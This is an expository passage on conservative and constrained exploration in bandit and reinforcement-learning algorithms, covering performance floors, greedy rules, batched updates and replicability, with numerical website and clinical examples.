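A reserve of 0.45 clicks is enough for a page's first trial only because a page's reward can't fall below zero. If a page might trigger a refund worth 100 clicks, its first trial would need a reserve of 100.45 clicks, which would take 2,009 showings of the default to build up. Building up a reserve makes little sense for actions that can injure someone, and engineers restrict the permitted actions instead.

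### What the floor costs in learning

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB keeps the floor in every round, and its regret over T rounds is at most of order

√(T·K·L) + K·L/(α·μ₀)

K is the number of alternatives, as before. L comes from the confidence margin and grows very slowly with T. (KL here means K times L, not the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) The first term is UCB's worst-case loss without a floor. The second is the additional loss due to the floor. Its denominator is the amount that showing the default once adds to the budget, so halving α doubles this term.

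The plan of saving first and learning afterwards, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, does much worse. Before learning, it must save enough to cover UCB's worst-case loss over the whole run, which grows with the square root of T. The number of rounds this takes is that loss divided by α·μ₀, and in each of them the site may be showing an inferior page. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the order of UCB's regret by 1/(α·μ₀), which is 20 in the example, while Conservative UCB only adds a term. For 10,000 visitors, UCB's worst-case loss is about 680 clicks, ignoring a constant factor. Dividing by 0.05 gives more than 13,000 showings of the default, so BudgetFirst would still be saving when the run ended.

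No algorithm can avoid the added term altogether. Wu and colleagues show that any rule that keeps the floor will, for some set of alternatives, have expected regret of at least

K/(51.5·α·μ₀) or √(K·T)/7.2, whichever is larger

(with the constants rounded, and for runs that aren't very short). Apart from L and constant factors, this matches the upper bound.

The two bounds match in how they grow, but for a particular website they can be far apart. In the example, the lower bound is 28 clicks. This comes entirely from the second expression, and the part due to the floor would matter only if α were below about 0.6 percent. Wu and colleagues also give a more detailed upper bound that uses the gaps between the pages. With the refined margin, this bound is about 6,500 clicks for 10,000 visitors, although a site that never explored would lose only 1,000. The bound becomes informative at roughly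 75,000 visitors. On a shorter run, the floor guarantee still holds, but the bound does not show that learning will bring in more clicks than never exploring.

Simulations are better evidence for that. Averaged over about 4,000 runs per setting, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB at α = 0.1, but worse as α approached zero. Not knowing μ₀ beforehand made little difference. In that case, the algorithm estimates the default page's value and checks the budget against the highest value that page could plausibly have. The first trial still comes after nine showings, because both sides of the constraint scale with μ₀.

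The lower bound holds even if the company checks its revenue only at the end of the run, so relaxing the constraint this way doesn't improve the order of the worst-case regret. It does help a lot in practice. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that has to meet the target only in the last round, did very well in the same simulations, but its revenue fell below the floor in the early rounds.

### Ways to make the algorithm less cautious

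In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could look up the true budget, which no real system can do. Its regret was almost the same as UCB's. The floor itself therefore added very little regret in that test, and nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from estimating the budget too pessimistically.

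Garcelon and colleagues changed the original algorithm in two ways. The original takes a pessimistic value for each page and adds these up, as if the site had overestimated every page at once. Their version starts from the rewards the site has actually collected and subtracts a single margin for luck in the total. When the candidate fails the check, the original shows the default page, while their version shows the page with the highest upper limit among those that pass, so the site may still learn something from the visit.

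The tests used 70 random problems, each with ten pages, a limit of 5 percent and a million rounds. In the problem where the changes helped least, the new budget estimate alone cut regret by 43 percent, the new choice rule alone by 12 percent, and the two together by more than 51 percent. Regret also fell by more than half in a test with real joke ratings, where each run simulated a new user whose taste the system had to learn. The worst-case bound changed only in its constants, so such bounds are a poor guide for choosing between two algorithms.

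Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the floor by requiring the system to meet it only at checkpoints, such as the days when a manager reviews the accounts. At each step, the system calculates whether it could still return to the floor by using the baseline until the next checkpoint. The floor adds less regret as the checkpoints move farther apart, and with long enough intervals the regret bound is the same as with no floor. This works only if the checkpoints are scheduled in advance and the schedule is given to the system. If a check can come at any time, the system has to stay above the floor in every round.

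### When visitors differ

The setting so far assumes that every visitor responds to a page in the same way. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the method to problems where the best action depends on the situation, such as matching ads to people. They describe each action in each situation by d numbers and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights that are the same for everybody. The baseline is a policy that may choose different ads for different people.

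The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights. It picks the ad that looks best under the most favorable weights in the set, but shows it only if the total would stay above the floor under the least favorable ones. Otherwise it shows the baseline's ad. With high probability, the total stays above the floor in every round, and the number of rounds that use the baseline has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run. After the last of those rounds, the algorithm behaves like the unrestricted method. A tighter limit on losses increases the reward given up to stay above the floor, while a nearly optimal baseline reduces it, because using such a baseline loses little.

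In simulations with 100 actions, ordinary linear UCB was below the floor in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the floor was strict, while the conservative version was never below it. However, the simulated rewards followed the weighted-sum rule exactly. If rewards from real users don't, the set of plausible weights can exclude the weights that best fit them, and the proof no longer applies.

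A floor on the total also does little to protect small groups. Suppose 1 percent of visitors have unusual tastes. The site could forever show them pages that earn nothing, and if the rest of its traffic did as well as the baseline, its total would be only about 1 percent below the baseline, well within a 10 percent limit. An operator could set a separate floor for each group, but each group's exploration budget would then have to build up from that group's visits alone.

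### When actions change what happens later

In a bandit, going back to the baseline always rebuilds the budget, but it may not when actions have lasting effects. A shop that has run down its stock in a failed experiment can return to its old ordering rule, but it will earn less than usual for a while because its shelves are empty. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to analyse this problem for Markov decision processes, and much of it is about how to define the floor.

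To judge a learning system against the baseline, Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies the system actually used and compare its expected total reward with the baseline's, starting from the same state. They chose this over three alternatives. The first compares long-run average rewards, but a policy can have a good long-run average and still do badly in its first months, when a manager would be watching. The second compares the rewards actually received. Even the best possible policy could then fail through bad luck, and the slack needed to allow for luck grows with the square root of the time elapsed. The third compares expected totals over everything the learning system might have done, which is a sensible aim, but nobody can check it because each system runs only once.

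CUCRL2 estimates, with margins of error, how each action changes the state and how much reward it brings. It then finds the policy that looks best under favorable assumptions. Before using that policy, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward from it and all earlier policies, and runs the baseline instead if the total is too low. With high probability, total reward never falls below the floor, and regret grows at the same rate as it would without the floor. But the system may have to run the baseline for on the order of √T steps, while the bandit algorithms need a roughly fixed number. If the process restarts from the same state after a fixed number of steps, the number of baseline runs grows only logarithmically.

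The proof assumes that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. Even a warehouse fails this condition if one possible policy is never to order anything, because empty shelves then stay empty. If a robot breaks its arm or a patient dies, no policy leads back to the earlier state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases where people most want a guarantee. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether conservative exploration needs such a strong assumption. Their main test was an inventory problem with room for six items, where the baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 stayed at or above the floor at every setting of α, while the unrestricted algorithm often fell below it.

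CUCRL2 keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, which is impossible when states are, say, camera images. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids modelling the environment. It estimates how well a new policy would do, with a margin of error, before anyone uses it. To do this, it reweights records of earlier runs, giving more weight to those the new policy would have been likely to produce. The method works only if the possible policies overlap enough for runs under one to be informative about another. In practice this means adding some randomness to the actions or to the choice of policy. An operator who wants a performance floor in a complicated environment may therefore have to accept less predictable individual actions.

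### A floor in every episode

A floor under the running total becomes very loose after a long period of success. If a million visitors have clicked at a rate of 0.6 and the floor is 0.45, the site has 150,000 more clicks than the floor requires. It could then get no clicks from the next 333,000 visitors without breaking the constraint, though Conservative UCB is very unlikely to let that happen.

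*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) imposes a stricter rule. The system acts in episodes of H steps that all start from the same state, as when a robot repeatedly walks from one point to another. In every episode, the policy in use must have an expected total reward of at least γ. The baseline's expected total exceeds γ by κ, so the system can use policies whose expected total is at most κ below the baseline's. Extra reward earned in one episode doesn't loosen this limit in later ones.

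The system can still mix the baseline with something new inside an episode. Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, first computes an optimistic policy. It then considers combinations that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy after that. It computes a pessimistic estimate of each combination's total reward and chooses the one with the fewest baseline steps whose estimate still reaches γ. Suppose that γ is 2.2, that this combination has an estimate of 2.4, and that the combination with one fewer baseline step has an estimate of 1.9. At the one step where the two differ, StepMix follows the optimistic policy with probability (2.4 − 2.2)/(2.4 − 1.9) = 0.4 and the baseline otherwise, which brings the estimate to exactly 2.2. If there is so little data that even the baseline's estimate is below γ, the system uses the baseline.

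With high probability, StepMix stays at or above the floor in every episode. With S states, A actions and M episodes, its regret is of order √(H³·S·A·M), the same as without a floor, plus a term that depends on M only through logarithms. The main part of that term is H³·S·A·Δ₀/κ², where Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy. Halving the tolerance κ quadruples this part.

A 2022 lower bound for the looser floor, which applies to the running total, has κ·(κ + Δ₀) where StepMix's bound has κ². Li and colleagues call the difference a small constant factor, which is fair if κ is about as large as Δ₀. If the baseline is 0.5 short of the best policy (Δ₀ = 0.5) and the tolerance is 0.1 (κ = 0.1), the factor is six, and another part of the added term grows with the number of states. Whether the stricter floor must make the added term larger is an open question, because the lower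 bound applies to the looser one.

Li and colleagues offer a simpler algorithm, EpsMix, with the same formal guarantee. Before each episode, it tosses a weighted coin to choose either the optimistic policy or the baseline, then follows that policy for the whole episode. The floor holds on average over the coin toss, so in some episodes the robot follows a policy that is expected to fall below it. StepMix avoids this, but its floor applies to a policy's average result, so a single walk can still end badly.

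In small simulated problems with five states and three steps per episode, neither algorithm fell below the floor, while an unrestricted method did so early. Of two earlier methods for strict floors that were compared with StepMix, one explored sooner but lost more reward overall, and the other never left the baseline.

If an operator has no written policy, only records of past behavior (from human staff, for example), Li and colleagues first learn a cautious policy from the records and use it as the baseline. The guarantee still holds if there are enough records, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance.

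### When the baseline's own value changes

All the methods described so far rely on a baseline whose value, or relation to the situation, stays fixed. Wu and colleagues also studied an adversarial version in which an opponent sets the rewards of the alternatives, but the baseline's reward stays at μ₀. The extra regret in their bound then rises from K·L/(α·μ₀) to K·L²/(α·μ₀)².

In practice, a default page can become more or less popular. Suppose that Zonlex's algorithm has settled on an alternative with a click rate of 0.52, against 0.50 for the default, and that after 100,000 visitors it is about 7,000 clicks above the floor. Tastes then change so that the default would get 0.60, which raises the true floor to 0.54. The site now gets 0.02 fewer clicks per visitor than the floor requires, and its total falls below the floor after another 350,000 visitors. The operator can't see this in the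 log, because the algorithm still uses 0.50 for μ₀ and never shows the default again. If demand for everything fell by a fifth instead, the default would get 0.40, and a guarantee based on last year's revenue would fail whatever the site did. An operator can guard against the first problem by continuing to show the default to a small share of visitors, at the permanent loss of a few clicks.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives a guarantee that survives such changes. It compares the system with what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds, and it holds even if an opponent alters the rewards every round without seeing which action the system has just drawn. The guarantee is also much tighter. After a million visitors, a 10 percent limit allows Zonlex to be 50,000 clicks behind its default. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, DUET,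 keeps the expected shortfall to the order of the logarithm of the run's length. For a million visitors that logarithm is about 14, though constant factors could make the real figure considerably larger. DUET's guarantee also covers only the expected shortfall at any one moment fixed in advance, whereas Wu and colleagues' floor holds in all rounds at once with high probability.

DUET chooses at random between the baseline policy and one from a learning algorithm, each with probability one half at the start. It adjusts these probabilities using two running tests. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds its current allowance, DUET doubles the allowance, restarts the learner and gives it a smaller share of the rounds. If the baseline has fallen far enough behind the best fixed action, DUET doubles the learner's share. The learner's gains from phases in which it beat the baseline cover most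 of what it can lose in the next phase.

In the problems that Hu and colleagues study, each action combines several components, and the result requires the baseline to use every component with some positive probability. DUET can then learn about alternatives even while it follows the baseline. For example, a shop's front page might have room for two of its three products, and the baseline might show products 1 and 2 to half the visitors and products 2 and 3 to the rest. It never shows 1 and 3 together, but it produces sales figures for each product, from which DUET can estimate what that pair would earn.

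Hu and colleagues prove that, without this coverage, requiring the expected shortfall against the baseline to stay logarithmic at all times can force regret against the best action up to the order of T/log T. Ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 at the square-root rate. For example, a site that may fall only a dozen or so clicks behind can try a page that might be worthless only a few dozen times. Spread over a million visitors, these trials leave long gaps in which the page could become the best one without anybody noticing. Wu and colleagues don't need coverage because the shortfall they allow grows with every visitor.

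A company that shows everyone the same landing page can't use DUET as it stands, because its baseline never shows the alternatives. It would first have to switch to a default that shows each alternative to a few visitors at random. It would also have to accept any resulting loss, since DUET would be compared with the new default instead of the old one. Showing the alternatives very rarely keeps this loss small but slows learning, because when conditions are steady, the bound on DUET's regret against the best action grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the baseline's least-used component.

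## Theorems on exploring rarely, on a schedule, or identically each time

Requiring a minimum total reward limits how much a system can lose by exploring, but not when it explores or how often its policy changes. Other theorems cover systems that are forbidden to explore deliberately, can change their policy only a few times, or must take the same actions whenever they run in the same conditions.

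### A rule that never explores

A greedy rule always takes the action with the highest current estimate, like the site that got stuck on its 50-cent page. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give several reasons to use one. No user gets a seemingly worse action for the benefit of later users, and the system is simpler to build. On some platforms there is no alternative because users choose for themselves, as when a shop cannot force its customers to try an unreviewed product.

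Suppose a known action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a new one gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, and the greedy rule then never takes the new action again. Later failures can also make the rule drop the action, and the total probability that it ever does so is 0.4/0.6, or two in three, by a standard result on random walks. The average loss over a million rounds is then about 67,000, compared with 100,000 for a system that never tried the new action.

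If the system takes the new action 100 times before it begins to compare, the chance of getting stuck falls to about 3.5 percent. But no fixed number of initial trials brings that chance to zero, so the expected regret still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

### When differences between users do the exploring

A greedy rule can learn if its users differ enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers decisions such as choosing a treatment from a patient's medical record. A vector X of d numbers describes each patient, and the expected result of treatment i is the weighted sum Xᵀβᵢ, where each treatment has its own unknown weights βᵢ. After every patient, the system re-estimates the weights by least squares and gives the next patient the treatment with the highest predicted result.

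Bastani and colleagues call their main condition covariate diversity. For some λ₀ above zero and every vector u,

λ_min( E[ X·Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, and the indicator 1{…} keeps only the patients for whom Xᵀu is at least zero. If u is the difference between the two treatments' estimated weights, the flat boundary Xᵀu = 0 divides the possible patients into two groups, and each group gets one treatment. The condition requires the patients on either side of any such boundary to vary in every direction. Each treatment therefore keeps receiving patients varied enough to correct all of its estimated weights, however wrong the estimates are. With two treatments, and not too many patients close to the true boundary, the greedy rule's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, which is the best order any algorithm can achieve.

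The smallest example has a single feature, +1 for younger patients and −1 for older ones, with equal numbers of each. In this model, a treatment that helps younger patients must harm older ones by the same amount. If a few bad results make the system underrate a treatment for younger patients, it will overrate the same treatment for older ones and give it to them. Their results then correct the mistake. At any time, each treatment is being given to one of the two age groups, so the system keeps learning about it.

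As Bastani and colleagues point out, the condition rules out rewards with an intercept, a constant part that is the same for everybody. With an intercept, a treatment can look worse for all patients. Nobody then receives it, and the system is in the same position as after the failed first trial. So the theorem doesn't cover the two-page website, where one page is better for every visitor.

When users do vary enough, a greedy rule nearly matches the best Bayesian regret rate (regret averaged over prior beliefs about the problem) that any algorithm can reach, according to *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020). Even slight variation can be enough, though the guarantee weakens as variation decreases. If each user's features include random variation with standard deviation σ, the greedy rule's regret grows at most as √T/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bastani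 and colleagues cite a test on 524 public datasets in which a greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Slivkins and colleagues describe the large-scale experiments as mixed, because some of them confirm the need to explore.

An operator may not know in advance whether the users vary enough, so Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily. After t₀ rounds it begins to check, for every action, whether the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of X·Xᵀ over that action's users is at least λ₀t/4. If any action fails the check, the system switches permanently to an ordinary algorithm that explores. Greedy-First's regret is logarithmic with or without covariate diversity. In the example with two age groups, setting t₀ to 1,000 keeps the chance of an unnecessary switch below 0.1 percent.

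If some action is worse for every user, Greedy-First always switches to exploring eventually, because that action attracts too few users to pass the check. Bastani and colleagues see the switch as an opportunity for operators to decide whether to explore the neglected action or drop it permanently. Few other algorithms give operators such clear notice before exploration begins.

### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly which problems a greedy rule can solve. They assume that the system has a finite list of possible reward functions, including the true one, and that each function gives a mean reward for every action. A decoy is another function on the list that gives the correct mean reward for its own best action, although that action is actually a poor one. If a system keeps taking that action, its average reward matches the decoy's prediction, so the results give it no reason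 to try another.

Suppose a shop sells 75 − 5p units a day at price p. Its best price is 7.50, which brings in 281 a day. The shop's early sales happen to suggest a demand of 100 − 10p instead, for which the best price is 5. Both formulas predict sales of 50 units and revenue of 250 at that price. The shop therefore keeps charging 5 and becomes more certain that it will sell 50 units a day, but it can't learn from those sales which formula is right. Bastani and colleagues cite several proofs that greedy pricing can settle on such an "uninformative price".

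If the true function has no decoy on the list, the greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically. This would hold for the website if the two click rates were known to add up to 1.1, because a measured rate of 0.5 for page A would then imply a rate of 0.6 for page B. If there is a decoy and the system starts by trying each action once, it has some chance of taking the decoy's best action forever.

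The proof gives only a very weak lower bound on this chance, of order e^(−cK/Γ²), where c is a constant, K is the number of actions, and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the decoy and any other function on the list for the same action. With two actions and a Γ of 0.1, the exponent is −200c. The actual chance can be much higher, as in the simple example above, where a greedy system got stuck two times in three. An operator can use the theorem to check whether a greedy rule can fail, but not to estimate how often it will.

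Most standard problems have decoys. Slivkins and colleagues find them in almost all versions of three kinds of bandit: those where the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, those where it is a polynomial, and those where the only assumption is that similar actions have similar rewards. When users differ and rewards are weighted sums, greedy rules succeed if the users are varied enough and may fail otherwise. If the system knows only that similar users respond similarly, greedy rules can fail on almost all problems, however varied the users are. The same division holds for reinforcement learning in episodes, with a greedy rule that picks the most likely model of the environment and acts on it.

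The successes of greedy rules give little reason to prefer them to other algorithms, because Slivkins and colleagues prove that when there is no decoy, any algorithm succeeds if it avoids actions that offer neither information nor a good reward.

### Changing the policy only a few times

An operator who wants to test every policy before it goes live needs a limit on the number of updates. In a batched bandit, the system divides the run into M batches, fixes its policy at the start of each batch, and uses the results only when that batch ends, so it makes M − 1 updates. Clinical trials often work this way, because doctors treat many patients before the first results come in.

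Surprisingly few updates are enough. Suppose a site shows its two pages equally often until it can tell which is better. After t visitors its averages are accurate to about 1/√t, so any gap that it has not yet noticed is at most about that large. If the next update comes at visitor t′, the unnoticed gap can cost about t′/√t by then. A good schedule makes this cost the same in every batch. Call it R. The first batch ends at visitor R, because the gap could still be as large as 1, and each later batch ends at R times the square root of the previous end. The ends are R, R^(3/2), R^(7/4) and so on. If the last of them is to fall at visitor T, then

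R = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For a million visitors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives the following.

| Updates | Made after visitor | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 | 1,250 |
| No limit | | 1,000 |

An algorithm that updates only once is explore-then-commit. Each further batch roughly halves the distance between the exponent of T in the regret bound and 1/2, so the number of batches needed to get within a constant factor of the best rate grows as log log T. Going from a million visitors to a trillion adds only one update. A live product that updates every few hours makes far more updates in a year than this theory requires.

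Gao, Han, Ren and Zhou proved in 2019 that no schedule can do much better, even if the system chooses when to end each batch as it runs. Their lower bound matches the formula apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends only on the number of batches. The reasoning resembles the derivation above. In any schedule, at least one batch is long compared with the data available at its start, and a gap slightly too small to detect by then adds about R to the regret before the batch ends. A site that wants regret near the square root of T must therefore make on the order of log log T updates.

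The guarantee concerns the worst possible gap, and on a particular site, making few updates can increase regret much more. Suppose two pages have click rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and the site uses the schedule with three updates and the same confidence margins as UCB. At visitor 1,600 the margins are still too wide to separate the pages, so the site keeps splitting its traffic until visitor 63,000. By then it has lost about 3,150 clicks, whereas UCB would lose about 250 over the whole run. To keep regret logarithmic on every site, as UCB does, a system needs on the order of log T/log log T batches.

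Rare updates can also be large. At visitor 63,000 the site stops showing page A, which half of its visitors had been getting. The policy that takes effect at visitor 398,000 stays in place for the remaining 602,000, along with any mistake in it. An operator who also wants gradual changes has to limit the size of each update separately. If no update could move more than a tenth of the traffic, the site would need five updates to remove page A and would lose clicks until the last one.

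### Few updates when actions have lasting effects

In a Markov decision process with S states and H steps per episode, a deterministic policy specifies an action for each of the H·S combinations of state and step, and a single update may change all of them. The number of updates is called the switching cost.

A simple way to limit the number of policy updates is to count how often the system has taken each action in each state at each step, and to recompute the policy only when one of these counts has doubled. With H steps, S states and A actions, there are H·S·A counts, and each can double at most about log₂ M times over M episodes. A problem with three steps, five states and two actions therefore needs at most about 600 updates in a million episodes.

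Qiao, Yin, Min and Wang showed in 2022 that about H·S·A·log log T updates are enough for regret that grows as the square root of T, where T is the total number of steps. They also proved that any algorithm with regret of that order needs about as many. Even an algorithm whose regret only has to grow more slowly than T needs on the order of H·S·A updates. In some environments, a deterministic policy can test only one uncertain choice per episode, so the system has to switch to a different policy to test each one. A policy that picks actions at random can test many choices without an update, but then nobody can predict which action a given user will get.

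### Taking the same actions on every run

With a fixed schedule, an operator knows when the policy may change, but not what it will change to. In *Replicable Bandits*, Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023) introduced a requirement that also covers what the policy changes to. They argue that policy makers hesitate to use algorithms whose behaviour depends heavily on chance.

Suppose an algorithm runs twice on the same bandit problem. Both runs use the same internal random numbers ξ, which an operator can arrange by reusing a seed, but the rewards in the two runs are independent. Let aₜ and a′ₜ be the actions they take in round t. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for any reward distributions,

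Pr[ (a₁, …, a_T) = (a′₁, …, a′_T) ] ≥ 1 − ρ

The runs must agree on all T actions, not just the final choice. Health trials use a different, large-sample definition of replicability. A system that always takes the same action is perfectly replicable, but it doesn't learn. An algorithm that learns anything can't reach ρ = 0, because there is always some chance that one of the runs gets very misleading data.

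UCB is far from replicable. It compares its scores in every round, so one extra click among the first few visitors can change which page it shows next, and the two runs soon differ. Making it replicable requires changing both how it turns an average into a decision and how often it does so.

The first change is to round averages to a randomly shifted grid. Suppose page B's average is 0.587 in one run and 0.603 in the other, and the system rounds each average to the middle of a cell 0.2 wide. Both runs get the same rounded value unless a cell boundary falls between the two averages. If both runs use the same random shift, the chance of a boundary falling there is 0.016/0.2, or 8 percent. Fixed boundaries would not work as well, because a page whose true rate happened to lie on a boundary would get different values in about half of all pairs of runs, however many visitors had seen it.

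Reducing the 8 percent to 4 requires the two averages to be twice as close, which takes four times as much data. The amount of data needed for replicability therefore grows as 1/ρ².

The second change is to decide less often, because the two runs can diverge at every decision. Esfandiari and colleagues show that plain UCB with replicable averages would have to take each action at least K²T² times, far more than the T rounds available. They instead use about log T batches, each longer than the one before. Within a batch, the system takes every remaining action equally often. At the end of the batch, it drops any action whose average is below the best average by more than a threshold, which it draws at random from a range, again using the shared random numbers. The two runs disagree about an action only if the threshold falls between the gaps they measured for that action.

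### What replicability costs

Esfandiari and colleagues prove a regret bound K²/ρ² times the usual one, which is a factor of 1,600 for two pages and ρ = 0.05. The algorithm's constants add to the problem on runs of ordinary length. With click rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and a million visitors, it could not drop page A, because it would have to show each page more than two million times before its threshold was small enough. The site would divide a third to a half of its traffic evenly between the two pages, then show everyone else whichever page came first in its list. Its behaviour would be almost perfectly replicable, but it would not have learned which page was better.

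Komiyama, Ito and colleagues (2024) found in *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits* that requiring replicability need not multiply the whole regret. Their simplest algorithm, Replicable Explore-then-Commit, works in phases.

1. In each phase the site shows all pages equally often, with at least four times as many showings as in the phase before.
2. It measures the gap between the best average and the second best.
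3. It draws a number U between 0 and 1 from the shared random numbers.
4. If the gap is at least 2 + U times a margin, it shows the leading page for the rest of the run. Otherwise it starts another phase.

The margin is the larger of two quantities. One is large enough to make a wrong choice unlikely over T rounds, which takes about log T/Δ² showings for a gap of Δ. The other is large enough to make the two runs agree, which takes about 1/(ρΔ)² showings, with a factor that grows only as log log T. The same showings serve both purposes, so the costs add instead of multiplying. For two pages, the regret is of order

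log T/Δ + log((log T)/ρ)/(ρ²Δ)

Only the first term grows as fast as log T, so on a long enough run it becomes much larger than the second. The replicable algorithm then does as well as an ordinary one, up to a constant factor.

The required run can be very long. As a rough guide for practitioners, Komiyama and colleagues suggest that this algorithm's extra regret is negligible once log T is at least log(K/ρ)/ρ². For two pages and ρ = 0.05, log T must be about 1,476, which means a run of some 10^641 visitors. With a million visitors, the condition holds only if the operator accepts a ρ of about 0.36, which would allow more than a third of repeat runs to differ. The theorem matters for theory because it shows that the multiplying factor was unnecessary, but no real website will run long enough to achieve strict replicability with negligible extra regret.

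Simulations over 10,000 rounds give a better idea of the loss in practice. Komiyama and colleagues tuned the replicable algorithms' constants for these simulations because the constants from the proofs are so conservative. Their more general method, Replicable Successive Elimination, can also drop actions one at a time.

| Algorithm | Regret, first problem | Regret, second problem |
|---|---|---|
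| UCB (not replicable) | 338 | 114 |
| Elimination, Esfandiari and colleagues | 1,071 | 884 |
| Replicable Explore-then-Commit | 597 | 1,957 |
| Replicable Successive Elimination | 626 | 683 |

The best replicable algorithm had nearly twice UCB's regret in one problem and six times as much in the other. Replicable Explore-then-Commit did badly in the second problem because it keeps trying every action, including obviously poor ones, until it can tell the top two apart.

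Some of the cost is unavoidable. Imagine a series of websites on which page A starts out better than page B by Δ and ends up worse by Δ. For any given seed, the system must change its final choice somewhere along the series, and near that point two runs will often disagree. To keep disagreements down to a share ρ, the system has to confine them to about a share ρ of the series, so it must measure the gap to within about ρΔ. That takes on the order of 1/(ρΔ)² showings. Komiyama and colleagues prove that for some pair of pages with gap Δ, the regret of any ρ-replicable algorithm is at least of order

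1/(ρ²·Δ·log(1/(ρΔ))) or T·Δ, whichever is smaller

With Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this is about 755 clicks, ignoring a constant factor. Lai and Robbins's bound for an ordinary algorithm was 68.

If the gap can be anything, replicability increases worst-case regret however long the run. A lower bound by Ahmadi, Bhandari and Blum (2024) shows that the worst-case regret of a ρ-replicable algorithm is at least of order √T/ρ, which for ρ = 0.05 is twenty times the best ordinary rate. For a million visitors that is 20,000 clicks, as many as a site whose pages differ by two percentage points would lose by showing everybody the worse page. The result that replicability adds no regret in the long run still holds, because it applies to a fixed gap, whereas the worst-case gap shrinks as the run gets longer.

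### Replicability with limits on harm

None of these algorithms limits what a trial can do to users while the system is learning. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) adds such limits. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the average cost must stay below a set level. On a website, the cost could be complaints, and the limit could be 5 percent of visitors complaining.

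Dropping actions one by one works badly here because the best permitted strategy is often a mixture, such as showing one page to 70 percent of visitors and another to 30 percent, and an action that looks poor early on may belong in it. Bollini and colleagues therefore begin with DEBORA, a replicable version of UCB that never drops an action. It chooses the action with the highest score, computed from rounded averages, and repeats it until that action's total number of uses has doubled. For two pages and a million visitors, this gives at most 40 periods, each with a fixed policy.

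With soft constraints, the system may exceed a limit at first. Its regret and its total excess over the limits both grow as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With hard constraints, it must stay within every limit in every round, with high probability. This requires the operator to supply a strategy known to be safe by some margin, much as conservative exploration requires a baseline.

The hard version mixes the safe strategy with a more promising one. Suppose the default page draws complaints from 2 percent of visitors, and a new page could plausibly draw them from as many as 14 percent. The new page could exceed the 5 percent limit by 9 points, and the default is 3 points below it, so the site shows the default to 9/(9 + 3), or 75 percent, of its visitors and the new page to the rest. Even in the worst case, complaints average 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 14 = 5 percent. The limit applies to the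 mixture, so each visitor who gets the new page may still have a 14 percent chance of complaining.

Bollini and colleagues say that requiring replicability worsens performance almost not at all in constrained problems. This is true of how regret grows with T, but their bounds also contain a factor of 1/ρ and high powers of the number of actions. With two pages, one limit and ρ = 0.05, the margin in their formula still exceeds 100 percentage points after a million showings. The site would therefore have to assume that every visitor might complain about the new page, and could never show it to more than about 3 percent of them at a time. The algorithm shows that safety limits and replicability are compatible, but a practical version would need much narrower margins.

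### What a rehearsal can foretell

A replicable algorithm run twice with the same seed will very probably take the same actions both times, provided the reward distributions are also the same. An operator can therefore do a trial run, note what the system does, and restart it with the same seed for real use. The guarantee does not apply if users in the trial respond differently from the real ones.

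Suppose an operator rehearses Replicable Explore-then-Commit on a simulator in which pages A and B get clicks from 50 and 60 percent of visitors, and the system soon settles on page B. If page B really gets 52 percent, the gap is a fifth as large and takes about 25 times as much data to detect, so the live system will still be showing both pages long after the point at which the rehearsal stopped exploring. To trust the rehearsal, the operator would need a simulator with the right click rates, but an operator who knew those rates could pick the better page without a learning system. The operator could instead rehearse on real visitors from the same population, but the first run would then already show which page is better.

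The probability 1 − ρ is also an average over seeds. An algorithm with ρ = 0.05 might behave identically in every pair of runs for 90% of seeds, but differ in half of the pairs for the other 10%. If two runs differ, the definition puts no limit on how far apart they end up.

Replicability is more useful for checking a run afterwards. An investigator with the full log and the seed can replay any algorithm exactly, even one that isn't replicable. But Komiyama and colleagues point out that companies are often reluctant to release user data. If the algorithm is replicable, an outsider without that data can recruit similar users, run it with the published seed, and expect the same sequence of actions. They also mention trials and teaching software, where it may matter that the same patient or student would get the same treatment if the study were repeated.

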